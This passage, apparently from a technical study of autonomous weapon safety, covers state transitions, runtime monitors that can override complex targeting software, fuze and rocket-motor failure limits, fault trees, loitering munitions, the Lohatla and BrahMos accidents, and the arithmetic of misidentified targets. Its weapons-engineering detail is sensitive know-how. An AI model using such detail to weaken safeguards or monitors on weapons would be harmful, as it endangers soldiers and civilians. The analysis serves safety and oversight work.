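Suppose the vehicle's launcher can be unloaded, loaded and safe, or armed. Its turret can be locked, free or moving, and its tracks can be powered or unpowered. That makes 18 states. With five modes (transport, maintenance, training, patrol and engagement), there are 90 combinations, which a safety team can review one by one. There are also 8,010 possible transitions between combinations. The team would normally list the few dozen that the vehicle needs and forbid the rest.

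A transition between modes is invalid if it is forbidden, or if it is permitted but happens without its required conditions. Any sensible list of permitted transitions would exclude going straight from maintenance to armed. Going from patrol to engagement might be allowed only on a valid command, so it would be invalid if a garbled radio message triggered it. In its 2021 guide for unmanned systems, the Department of Defense recommends that designs prevent hazardous transitions and hazardous combinations of modes. An operator's console in training mode connected to a vehicle in engagement mode would be one such combination, because the operator could fire a real missile while thinking it was simulated.

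Machine learning makes it harder to trust that the list of states is complete. The Department warned that machines that learn may create new states, and even new modes, which the usual safety analysis cannot cover. Suppose the vehicle learns on patrol that enemies often appear on a particular footpath, and starts pointing its turret there in advance. If the safety team had analysed the turret only when it was still or following a detected target, they would not have assessed the risk of this new behaviour, such as the turret already pointing at the path when a farmer walks along it.

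The Department of Defense recommends that newly learned behaviour should not affect a vehicle's safety functions until someone has validated it, and that the operator should be able to switch learning off. If the vehicle keeps learning after validation, the changes to its decision logic make that validation void. In 2021 the Department expected nearly all machine-learning computing to be used for training away from the battlefield. This makes the problem more manageable, but a vehicle that receives newly trained software may still have states that nobody has analysed.

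### Checkpoints and monitors

If a program is too complex to check fully, engineers can put a simple safeguard between it and the hardware. In 2021 the Department of Defense coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where an operator or other software reviews what the system plans to do, then allows it or steps in. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can thoroughly verify a small checkpoint program of this kind, even when they cannot verify the program it checks.

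The Department also counts human oversight as a deterministic checkpoint. This is a loose use of "deterministic", because two operators may judge the same picture differently, and the same operator may judge it differently at different times.

Runtime assurance is the version that works without a person. The Department's example is ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft. In the invented vehicle, it would work roughly like this. The complex program sends a request to turn the turret to a certain bearing. A monitor checks the request and the turret's measured position against a few fixed rules about the current mode and where the turret may point. If the rules allow the movement, the request goes through. Otherwise, the monitor shuts out the complex program, and a simple recovery program stops the turret and makes the launcher safe.

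The monitor's boundary needs a margin because the turret takes time to stop. Suppose the turret turns at 60 degrees a second, the monitor checks it 20 times a second, and the brake slows it evenly to a stop in 0.2 seconds. The turret can turn 3 degrees between checks and another 6 degrees while braking. The boundary therefore has to be at least 9 degrees short of the nearest person the monitor protects.

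A monitor can only enforce rules that someone can write down simply, such as "never point between these two bearings." To enforce "never attack an ambulance," it would have to recognize ambulances, which would require the same kind of complex program that it was supposed to check. Runtime assurance is therefore much better at preventing unintended movements than attacks on unintended targets. It can still help with targets indirectly, for example by keeping the vehicle from firing outside an area the commander has approved.

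A monitor can also fail through a common-cause failure, in which it and the complex program are both wrong because they read the turret's position from the same faulty sensor. Monitoring also requires a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a turret, but a vehicle that stops halfway across a railway line could be hit by a train.

Under MIL-STD-882E, adding a monitor does not always reduce the work required on the complex program it monitors. If the monitor leaves time to catch a bad command, the complex program moves from control category 1 to category 2. For Critical mishaps, this lowers the required work from index 1 to index 2. For Catastrophic mishaps, both categories have index 1, so the programme still has to analyse the complex program's code. It avoids this only in category 3, where a control entity has to complete each command and there are several independent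 safeguards. This caution is reasonable for conventional software, but analysing a neural network's code may reveal little, and the same effort might do more good if spent on the monitor.

### What to count

The matrix and the index are mostly used before a weapon enters service. Once vehicles are running, counting what they do is a sensible way for an army to measure unintended operation.

| Count | What belongs in it | Exposure |
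|---|---|---|
| Uncommanded movements | Any movement of the turret, launcher or tracks without a valid command | Hours with that part under power, separately for each mode |
| Invalid transitions | Forbidden changes of state or mode, and permitted ones without their conditions | Changes of state or mode; powered hours for changes that nobody requested |
| Losses of link | Radio gaps longer than the preset time | Hours in which the vehicle needs the link |
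| Losses of control | The vehicle disobeys a valid command, or does not carry out its preset response to a lost link | Hours in operation |
| Failures to reach a safe state | The vehicle does not become safe within the time limit | Commands to become safe |
| Time to reach a safe state | Time from the command until someone or something verifies the safe state | The same commands |
| Monitor interventions | The monitor overrides the complex program | Hours in which the complex program is in control |

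Link losses and losses of control need separate entries. Radios fail often in war, and a vehicle that loses its link and then stops as planned is working properly. If the two were counted together, hundreds of harmless link losses could hide the one case in which the vehicle kept driving.

Separating the modes can change the risk level. The turret calculation was based on one uncommanded swing per 1,000 powered hours and somebody being within reach 2 percent of the time, with swings equally likely whether or not anyone was there. Suppose the fleet logged the expected ten swings in 10,000 hours, but eight of them came during the 1,000 hours of maintenance. Mechanics were within reach for 200 of those hours, and nobody was within reach at other times, so the overall figure is still 2 percent. About 1.6 swings would then happen with somebody within reach, rather than 0.2. The chance of a death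 would rise eightfold, to about one in 600 per mission, which moves the probability from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High.

The average time to reach a safe state can be misleading. If a vehicle takes 0.3 seconds on 198 occasions and 9 seconds on two, the average is under 0.4 seconds, but the two slow stops are the ones that could kill somebody. An army should therefore report the slowest times and the share that exceeded the limit. It should also count any case in which the vehicle never became safe as a failure, because leaving it out for lack of a finishing time would make the results look better than they are.

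The rate of monitor interventions is the hardest of these numbers to interpret. It could rise because the complex program is getting worse, the vehicle has moved to a harder area, or someone has tightened the monitor's rules. It could be zero because the program is excellent or because the monitor is broken. Reviewers need to separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones and search the logs for times when the monitor should have intervened but did not. Sending the monitor forbidden requests in tests would also show whether it still works.

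### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun had a powered mount and some computerized controls but was not autonomous. Early suspicion fell on the software.

A few days later, the defence minister told parliament that eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns had been standing 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The guns had two firing modes. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrels within boundaries the crew had set in advance. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and then clamped the barrel in position. The guns were in manual mode that day, so the computer's boundaries were not in use and the clamp was the safeguard.

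Technicians repaired a stoppage in the gun at the right-hand end while the other guns continued firing, which was normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in under a second.

Other accounts of the burst differ. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put its length at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds. Fifteen shots in an eighth of a second would be 120 a second from a single barrel, which is hard to believe of a gun this size. An early press story, which the Mail & Guardian also carried, described the gun spraying hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it, which does not fit the minister's account. If the burst lasted less than a second, no person could have intervened,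 and an automatic stop that took two seconds would have come too late.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*, from the minister's briefing that January, that a connection had broken between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun, and a lever for selecting the hand motor. The board's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The inquiry was not yet final, but the board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

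The swing was an unintended system operation, and the soldiers were unintended targets. The burst was also an inadvertent firing if the crew was not giving a fire command at that instant, but Lekota did not specify whether they were. A software monitor might not have helped, because if it could only send commands to the motor, it may have been unable to hold a gun whose mechanical linkage had broken. Under the 2021 American guide, the crew should also verify a weapon's state before each operation, and resuming fire after a repair would be an obvious time to do so.

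Counting uncommanded movements would probably not have given much warning either. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise, and all eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds each without trouble. The sheared pins were a better sign, because about a fifth of the guns had them and inspectors could have found them without anyone firing a shot. An army should therefore also count the damaged safety parts found per gun inspected, since it will miss faults like this one if it counts only what its weapons do.

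Whether anyone was negligent remains in dispute. The board and the police found no negligence and no software fault. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which limit how far it can turn, seemed to have been missing. He thought they would have blocked the swing and cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. Young had earlier told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in trials, and that he had heard the manufacturer had warned that the model was not designed for fully automatic control.

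Young and the board could both be partly right. The gun may have swung because a linkage broke, and nothing stopped it because the end-stops were missing. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician said that a later defence minister had confirmed the accident report was complete but had not published it. The politician demanded its release and asked why the static safety pins that limit the gun's firing area had not held it. The choice of remedy depends on what failed, because a stronger gearbox pin makes a swing less likely, while a working end-stop protects the next crew even if the pin breaks.

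## Inadvertent firing: failure rates for arming and launch

A programme that rates the risk of uncommanded turret movement can choose its own measure of exposure, and the risk level depends on that choice. Fuze designers have much less freedom because the American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, sets fixed numerical limits on how often a fuze may arm or explode too early, and always uses the number of fuzes as the measure of exposure.

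### The limits for fuzes and rocket motors

The limits in *MIL-STD-1316E* run from the fuze's manufacture to safe separation. "Functioning" means that the fuze sets off its explosive.

| Phase | Arming too early | Functioning too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
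| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) replaced revision E, and *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that revision F was still valid. The limits appear to be the same in both revisions, since the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a talk for fuze engineers, lists identical figures and has revision F among its references. The method of checking them changed. The foreword to revision F, reproduced in Lalbahadur's *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (2018), mentions "additional evaluation" of the failure rate and a new definition of common-cause failure.

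The limits on early arming loosen from one phase to the next, probably because the phases get shorter and fewer people are close by. If a missile spends ten years in depots and trucks and then takes two seconds to reach safe separation, one failure per million fuzes over the ten years is about one per 88 billion hours, while one per thousand over the two seconds is nearly two per hour. An hourly limit would make little sense for a two-second phase, so a limit per fuze is the better choice here.

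US Navy fuze designers count early arming as a failure even if nothing explodes. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes this as part of a deliberately conservative approach. An armed fuze needs only one more stimulus to go off, and whether it gets one depends partly on chance.

A fuze must also work when it should. Fowler gives a reliability target of up to 99.5 percent, which allows 5,000 duds in a million, while the safety target allows one early arming in a million before launch. The two aims often conflict, because making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable. He adds that such small failure rates are very hard to establish with adequate confidence. Showing a rate of one in a million with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

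To assess safe separation, reviewers assume that the warhead explodes at the shortest distance at which it can arm, according to a US Navy briefing published by NDIA. On that assumption, the chance of a hit on the launch platform, or of a hazardous fragment reaching a person, should be below one in 10,000. If it is higher, someone must formally accept the risk. The briefing also gives a probability of one in 100 for an early explosion. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, which is the upper bound of the Improbable level in MIL-STD-882E.

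Preventing a missile from launching inadvertently depends on the rocket motor's ignition system, which has its own standard, MIL-STD-1901. The current edition, *Munition Rocket and Missile Motor Ignition System Design, Safety Criteria for* (NPFC, 2002), allows at most one safety failure in a million before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence.

The invented fleet of robotic vehicles had two inadvertent firings in a year for 2,000 missiles loaded. If faulty ignition systems caused both, the rate was a thousand times the limit in MIL-STD-1901. But if an operator's accidental touch or a software error sent the fire command, the ignition systems worked as designed and the firings do not count against the limit. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard while the army that uses the weapon has a serious problem with inadvertent firing.

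NATO has parallel standards called STANAGs. The Navy briefing pairs STANAG 4187 with the fuze standard, STANAG 4368 with the ignition system standard, and STANAG 4497 with MIL-STD-1911, which covers explosives that soldiers place by hand. For a time, American designers had to comply with both sets of fuze rules. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a plan to add the NATO requirements to revision F and eventually replace it with a later edition of STANAG 4187.

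### Two independent safety features

These failure rates depend on the fuze's design, which must include at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming by itself. Different physical environments must enable the features, and at least one feature must depend on something that happens after the munition starts to move or after launch. Designers should avoid relying on conditions that a fuze could also encounter during transport or storage. Before the arming sequence starts, no single failure may be enough to arm the fuze.

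An environment is a physical condition that the fuze senses for itself, such as the acceleration of a launch, whereas a launch signal is only an event. Lalbahadur uses a proposed arming scheme that relies partly on such signals as an example of an invalid one. The difference matters for autonomous weapons because a program can send a signal by mistake but cannot make a missile accelerate in a crate.

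However, Revision E allowed the action that initiates a launch to count as an environment if it irreversibly committed the munition to completing the launch. If software gives the launch command, it removes one of the two safety features. The other remains in place until the launch itself.

If the hypothetical vehicle's software fires a missile by mistake, the missile accelerates and flies away just as it would after a proper command, so both safety features allow the fuze to arm, as designed. Fuze safety protects the launching force very well against faults in storage and handling, but gives almost no protection to people at the receiving end of an unintended launch.

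### The arithmetic of a fault tree

Engineers estimate these failure rates with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If two independent faults must both happen, their probabilities multiply. If either fault is enough, the probabilities add, minus the chance that both happen. Leaving out the subtraction makes little difference when the probabilities are tiny, but it can give impossible results when they are large. In an example from the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, three people each toss a coin. Simple addition gives a 150 percent chance that at least one of them gets heads, while the correct figure is 87.5 percent.

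If a fuze has two independent safety features and each fails in one fuze in 1,000, both will fail in one fuze in a million, which just meets the limit.

Now suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of each feature's failures have a cause that also makes the other feature fail, such as heat that damages both. Each feature fails in 1 in 1,000 fuzes, so a shared cause makes both fail in 10 fuzes per million. Both features fail from separate causes in another 0.98 fuzes per million, which brings the total to about 11 per million, or 11 times the limit. The next table shows what happens when the designers try to fix the problem.

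| Design | Separate failures, per million | Shared cause, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, each failing 1 in 1,000, nothing shared | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with 1 percent shared | 0.98 | 10 | 11 |
| A third feature, with the same cause defeating all three | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| Two features, with 0.1 percent shared | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two features, each failing 1 in 10,000, 1 percent shared | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

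Adding a third feature barely helps, because the shared cause defeats it too. Making the two features less alike or making both ten times better helps much more, though the second change still leaves the fuze slightly over the limit. The requirement for different environments therefore matters more than the number of safeguards.

Janow distinguishes common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way, from common-cause failures, in which they fail for the same reason. Two switches that both stick closed are a common-mode failure, even if one was rusty and the other had a manufacturing fault. If heat makes one switch stick and cracks the other, that is a common-cause failure, which designers would miss if they looked only for identical failures.

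People can also cause two safeguards to fail together. On 29 July 1967, a Zuni rocket fired accidentally from an aircraft on the carrier USS Forrestal. It hit another plane and started a fire that killed 134 people and wounded 161. According to the briefing NDIA published, two teams had each bypassed a safety, thinking the other one would still protect them. The two safeties were therefore not independent, and multiplying their failure rates would have given a badly wrong probability of both failing.

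The inputs to a fault tree are less certain than its results suggest. The Army center recommends basing them on conservative engineering judgment, handbooks and historical documents, and wants the tree to reflect how robust the design is rather than how well the factory has inspected its products. The tree's main purpose is to show that no single fault can cause the failure being analyzed. In the center's view, a calculation that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion does not serve that purpose.

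The analysis gives software even less credit, because guidance from the Army's fuze safety board assigns software and microprocessor logic a failure probability of around 100 percent. If software controls one of the two features in the example, the combined probability is 1 × 1 in 1,000, or a thousand times the limit. The hardware must therefore meet the limit by itself. Once it does, engineers don't need to analyze the software branch of the tree, because even a program that always failed could not push the result over the limit. This is stricter than the software control categories of MIL-STD-882E, which allow analysis and testing to establish confidence in a program.

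In an autonomous weapon, the rule prevents a neural network from weakening the fuze, however badly the network performs. But it also means that a fuze can pass its review with the same score whether the program that orders the launch is good or bad.

### When software starts the sequence

The strictest limit applies until the "intentional initiation of the arming sequence". This moment is easy to find in the log of a remotely operated vehicle, because an operator sends the arm message. On an autonomous vehicle, a program sends it, so the intention has to come from the person who set or verified the criteria.

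Suppose a coding error sometimes makes the invented vehicle skip the check against those criteria, so that it wrongly starts arming one in every 1,000 missiles it carries. If every valid electronic message counts as intentional, the strictest phase ends when the message arrives, the missile arms as designed, and the safety record shows no failure. If the start counts as unintentional, the weapon has armed without authority a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

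The second reading is better, because the people standing near the vehicle face the same danger either way. But it is unfair as a test of the fuze, since the fuze maker did not write the faulty program. An army could solve this by keeping the one-in-a-million limit for the fuze and setting a separate limit on unauthorized starts of the arming sequence per missile carried. The new limit would cover the whole chain from the target-selection software to the arm message, and someone other than the fuze maker would have to be responsible for meeting it.

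In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense states that systems that release weapons "cannot be controlled by AI functionality" and that AI should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming. It also recommends that the controls for engaging and firing be separate from other controls and not be operated by AI.

This is hard to reconcile with the guide's precept on consent to fire, which lets software give consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria. The two are consistent if a simple, conventional program gives consent after checking fixed criteria such as time and place. But if the criteria include "the object is a tank" and a neural network identifies tanks, the program fires whenever the network labels something a tank inside the permitted area. The network's output then determines whether the weapon fires, even though the network does not formally control it.

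The Department prefers human control of firing and wants a person to consent to the start of every mission. It is less clear about when a person should consent to fire. In one of its examples, launching the vehicle can authorize it to engage. In another, a person consents to fire after the vehicle has set off. A person who consents later may have a picture of the target, while someone who consents at launch has only a forecast of what the vehicle will find. A safety record should therefore include the time between the last human consent and each shot.

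Besides separate arm and fire messages, the Department recommends at least two independent safety features to prevent unintended release, each of which would stop a launch whether or not anyone had commanded it. Each weapon should also have a unique identifier and respond only to messages that carry it, so that a command meant for one missile does not fire its neighbour and a command for one vehicle does not arm another. Safety data should be stored in two areas of memory, and the system should compare them before use. These measures reduce the number of ways a single fault can cause an inadvertent firing, but the memory comparison will not detect an operator's wrong entry if both areas receive it.

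These precepts are all recommendations, and none includes a failure rate. The draft that Fornoff presented in 2018 was firmer, stating that the designers "shall" prevent unintended firing and that the operator "must" be able to abort the mission. By 2021, both words had become "should", and the Department had qualified the ability to abort with "if appropriate and feasible". Programmes that depart from a precept should document their reasons for review by the person with authority to accept the resulting risk.

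### Loitering, aborting and coming back

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. It may reach safe separation within seconds of launch and then search for another hour. If the fuze arms at safe separation, the weapon stays armed for that hour without a target.

The fuze limits are poorly suited to loitering munitions. Under revision E, they apply until safe separation or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". For a missile that flies straight at the enemy, these two moments come at about the same time. A loitering munition may turn back over its own troops, so they need protection until it explodes or someone makes it safe. The definition does not cover civilians under its flight path.

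Arming a munition later considerably reduces the danger that it will explode without a command. Suppose this happens on average once in 10,000 armed hours. If the munition arms at safe separation and then searches for an hour, 1,000 flights add up to 1,000 armed hours, and the chance of at least one such explosion is about one in ten. If it arms only for a final ten-second dive, the same number of flights adds up to less than three armed hours, and the chance is about one in 3,600. The fuze has the same hourly failure rate in both cases and would pass the same review.

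The Department of Defense considers late arming standard practice for crewed systems, but it also advises that the arm and fire messages should not both come from the vehicle itself. These conflict when the enemy is jamming the radio near the target, because an operator can then send the arm message only while the munition is still in contact, perhaps an hour before it needs to be armed. The alternatives are to let onboard software arm the munition later or to call off the attack when the link is down. An army that chooses early arming should at least report the resulting armed hours.

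Many loitering munitions will not find a target, and some of those will come back. The Department wants the abort function to be separate from the AI software so that the software cannot block it. The abort function may also need its own command path, because one radio fault could otherwise disable both it and the normal controls. The Department also suggests that an abort switch require two separate actions in a fixed order, to prevent accidental use. The second action takes time, though, and there may be only a few seconds to stop a munition diving at a friendly vehicle.

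When a weapon is recovered, the crew should be able to see that it is safe before they approach. The design should keep moving parts still and account for the people and equipment at the landing site. Operators should also be able to choose other recovery points before or during the mission, including places where a munition can destroy or permanently disable itself without hurting anyone.

Engineers wrote the fuze limits for munitions that normally fly once, but a loitering munition can be recovered and flown again. If it flies ten times and has the permitted one in 1,000 chance of arming before safe separation on each flight, the chance that it does so at least once is about one in 100. It would be reasonable to calculate the failure rate for this phase per launch instead of per fuze. After an abort, the one-in-a-million limit should apply again, since mechanics will handle the recovered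 munition as they handle a new one.

Mines raised similar problems earlier, because soldiers may have to walk past a mine or pick it up and lay it again. Janow's plans for revision F included the terms "de-armed" and "partially de-armed" for fuzes, and extra safety requirements for recovering and redeploying mines. Loitering munitions need the same terms, and a measure for each stage of flight.

| Stage | Event to count | Exposure |
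|---|---|---|
| Storage and transport | Arming or functioning without intent | Fuzes |
| Launch to safe separation | Early arming; early functioning | Launches |
| Search | Arming without authority; explosion without a valid command | Flight hours, with armed hours separate |
| Abort | Weapon does not become safe in time | Abort commands |
| Recovery | Weapon returns armed or in an unknown state | Recoveries |

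The number of munitions that return still armed can be higher than expected. If an army flies 5,000 sorties with one munition each, 40 percent of the munitions come back, and one in 1,000 of those fails to disarm, ground crews will face about two live munitions.

The rules fit small drones that drop hand grenades even less well. *MIL-STD-1316E* does not cover hand grenades or explosives that soldiers place by hand. A hand grenade's safety depends heavily on the soldier holding it, who decides when to arm it and then throws it clear. A drone removes that soldier and adds vibration, landings and a radio link. The US Army's fuze safety board reviews new applications of existing fuzes, which would presumably include a grenade fuze on an official drone. A unit that builds its own drones near the front is much less likely to ask for a review.

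### India's accidental launch of 2022

At about 7 pm on 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. Two days later, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 15 March, the defence minister told parliament that the missile had been released inadvertently during maintenance and inspection (Rediff, 2022). He called the missile system very reliable and announced a review of its operating and maintenance procedures.

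The missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan appears to have hurt nobody. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) describes it as unarmed and notes that it hit neither civilians nor a military target. Pakistan did not fire back, but such an accident could start a war between two nuclear powers, and MIL-STD-882E has no severity category for that risk.

The official explanation soon changed. In August 2022, the government dismissed three officers after a court of inquiry found that they had deviated from standard procedures, according to Business Standard's *Accidental firing of Brahmos missile*. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to the Delhi High Court, which declined to suspend his dismissal but asked the government to respond (*Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors*, 2023).

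The Air Force's reply, in March 2024, contained the first detailed account of the accidental firing. The missiles' "combat connectors" had stayed attached to a junction box on the Mobile Autonomous Launcher, which, despite its name, is a crewed vehicle and does not select its own targets. The inquiry found that the convoy commander had not made sure that all the missiles were disconnected before the launcher set off for an inspection, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The launcher's commander then launched a missile, which the Air Force called an "unsafe act". The rest of the crew knew the connectors were attached and did not stop him, according to the Air Force's reply as quoted in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

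In his petition, Sharma accused an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding safety pop-ups and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The Air Force denied that the air commodore was responsible for the unit's operations. Its inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, and it put the loss at 249 million rupees, or about $3 million. In a later filing, Sharma said that the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after a health check. He also said that nobody had told him the plan had changed from one missile to three, The Week reported. These competing claims were still unresolved in April 2025, when neither side had filed its written submissions and the judges put the case off until September, as the Delhi High Court's *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav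 Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) records.

By the Air Force's account, this was an inadvertent firing even though someone gave the launch command, because nobody with authority had called for a real launch. The ignition system probably did not fail, since the missile was connected and launched after receiving a command. A record that counted only hardware failures would therefore omit the incident.

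A fault tree with invented numbers shows how much such a record can miss. Suppose crews forget to disconnect a missile before one inspection in 200, the demonstration always includes a launch command, and on-screen warnings stop nine out of ten mistakes. An accidental launch would then occur in one of every 2,000 inspections, or 500 per million. An ignition system that just met the limit in MIL-STD-1901 would add one per million. Making that system ten times safer would reduce the total from 501 to 500.1 per million, while a second person who reliably checked the connectors could prevent most of the 500 launches caused by crew mistakes.

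If Sharma is right about the procedures, the accident also resembles the one on the Forrestal, since each person could believe that someone else was responsible for the connectors. An inspector could have found this weakness without any launch by counting the missiles that left the base with their connectors attached. The Department of Defense gives the example of a system that disables the communications that control firing when it is in training mode, so this safeguard does not depend on anyone remembering a cable.

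## Unintended targets: measuring misidentification

A vehicle whose launcher and fuze work perfectly will still destroy an ambulance if its software classifies the ambulance as an enemy truck. Engineers measure such mistakes in several ways, and a weapon can score well on most of these measures even when more than half of its missiles hit the wrong objects.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
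|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Targets detected ÷ targets in view | Whether the software labels them correctly |
| Probability of correct identification | Targets labelled correctly ÷ targets detected | Everything that is not a target |
| False-positive rate | Non-targets classified as targets ÷ non-targets examined | How many non-targets there are |
| False alarms per unit of area | Non-targets classified as targets ÷ square kilometres searched | How many real targets there are |
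| Share of wrong engagements | Engagements that strike a non-target ÷ all engagements | How many engagements there are |

The overall detection rate is the chance that the weapon recognizes a target in view as something to attack. It equals the probability of detection multiplied by the probability of correct identification. If the software detects 98 percent of enemy tanks and correctly identifies 97 percent of those, its overall detection rate is 95 percent.

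Mistaking one valid target for another, such as a tank for a rocket launcher, does not put anyone else in danger. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) does not count an attack based on such a mistake as a false attack.

False alarms per square kilometre are useful because nobody can count every bush and shadow that the software rejected. The figure equals the density of objects that could be mistaken for a target multiplied by the false-positive rate. With 20 such objects per square kilometre and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the weapon raises 0.4 false alarms per square kilometre.

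A commander mostly needs the share of wrong engagements, since it gives the probability that the next missile will hit an unintended target. The other four measures describe the software or the search, and none gives that probability by itself.

### The base rate

Suppose an area contains T targets and N non-targets, the overall detection rate is d, and the false-positive rate is f. If the weapon engages everything it classifies as a target, then:

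Share of wrong engagements = (N × f) ÷ (N × f + T × d)

Suppose a fleet of robotic vehicles examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. With a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the fleet engages on average 9.5 targets and 19.8 of the 990 other objects, so about two thirds of its engagements are wrong.

The same software classifies 98 percent of the objects correctly. Its accuracy is high because nearly all the objects are non-targets and the software rejects most of them, so the figure mostly counts decisions not to fire a missile. A program that rejected every object would be 99 percent accurate but would never attack a target.

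The result depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Wrong share | False-positive rate needed for a 5 percent wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 95% | 0.005% |

To keep wrong engagements to 5 percent when there are 10 targets, the fleet can make only 0.5 wrong engagements for its 9.5 correct ones. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent, or one non-target in 2,000, which is 40 times better than the software in the example. Improving detection hardly helps, because 66 percent of the engagements would still be wrong even if the software found every target.

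Real ratios of non-targets to targets can be worse. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports figures from a US Defense Science Board task force on the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that examined each sortie once and mistook one in 10,000 for a missile would engage about four aircraft. Even if it also engaged all nine missiles, nearly a third of its engagements would be wrong.

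The share of wrong engagements therefore depends on how many targets and non-targets are in the area, as well as on the weapon. A manufacturer can promise a detection rate and a false-positive rate under stated conditions, but somebody has to estimate those numbers before each mission. The absolute number of wrong engagements matters too, because a 5 percent share means one mistake in 20 engagements but 100 in 2,000.

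### Moving the threshold

Recognition software typically gives each object a score and classifies it as a target if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some false attacks but makes the software miss more targets. Missile defence involves the same trade-off, which Weiner and Rocklin's *Discrimination Performance Requirements* describes as a balance between false alarms and "leakage", meaning targets that the defence fails to detect.

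A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows the false-positive rate that comes with each detection rate. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use this simple model of one:

f = d ÷ ((1 − c) × d + c)

A higher c means a better sensor and software. Kish and colleagues set c to 100 in their examples. The software in the base-rate example, with its rates of 95 percent and 2 percent, has a c of about 931. If that software follows this curve, moving its threshold gives the following results for the same 1,000 objects.

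| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Targets missed | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 95 | 91% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 80% | 0.43% | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 5 | 5 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.027% | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 12% |

A stricter threshold that lowers detection by 15 percentage points removes almost four fifths of the wrong engagements, a trade many commanders would accept. Tightening it further brings smaller gains. On this curve, no threshold reduces the share of engagements that are wrong below about 9.6 percent, because at very strict settings correct and wrong engagements fall in proportion. To reach 5 percent, a fleet would need better software or a search area with fewer non-targets.

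Real software may do better or worse than this model at strict settings. The difference is hard to measure because tests at those settings produce few false positives.

### Munitions that search an area

Most of the public mathematical work on false attacks comes from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where Jacques and others studied munitions that fly over an area, search for a target and dive into the first object they classify as a target. Each munition can attack only once, so a false attack also ends its search for the real target.

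Jacques multiplies the density of false targets by the chance of attacking one on encountering it, and calls the product α, the false target attack rate. It is the number of false attacks per square kilometre that the munition would make if it could keep going. If false targets are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area A without a false attack is e^(−αA). If one target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance that the munition reaches it before making a false attack is:

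(1 − e^(−αA)) ÷ (αA)

The chance of destroying the target is this figure multiplied by the detection rate and by the chance that an attack on the target destroys it. In one of Jacques's examples, the munition searches 50 square kilometres, and the detection rate and the chance that an attack destroys the target are both 80 percent. The table gives the results for three false target attack rates, using a formula from Kish and colleagues for the chance of a false attack.

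| False target attack rate, per km² | Chance of destroying the target | Chance of attacking a false target | Wrong share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
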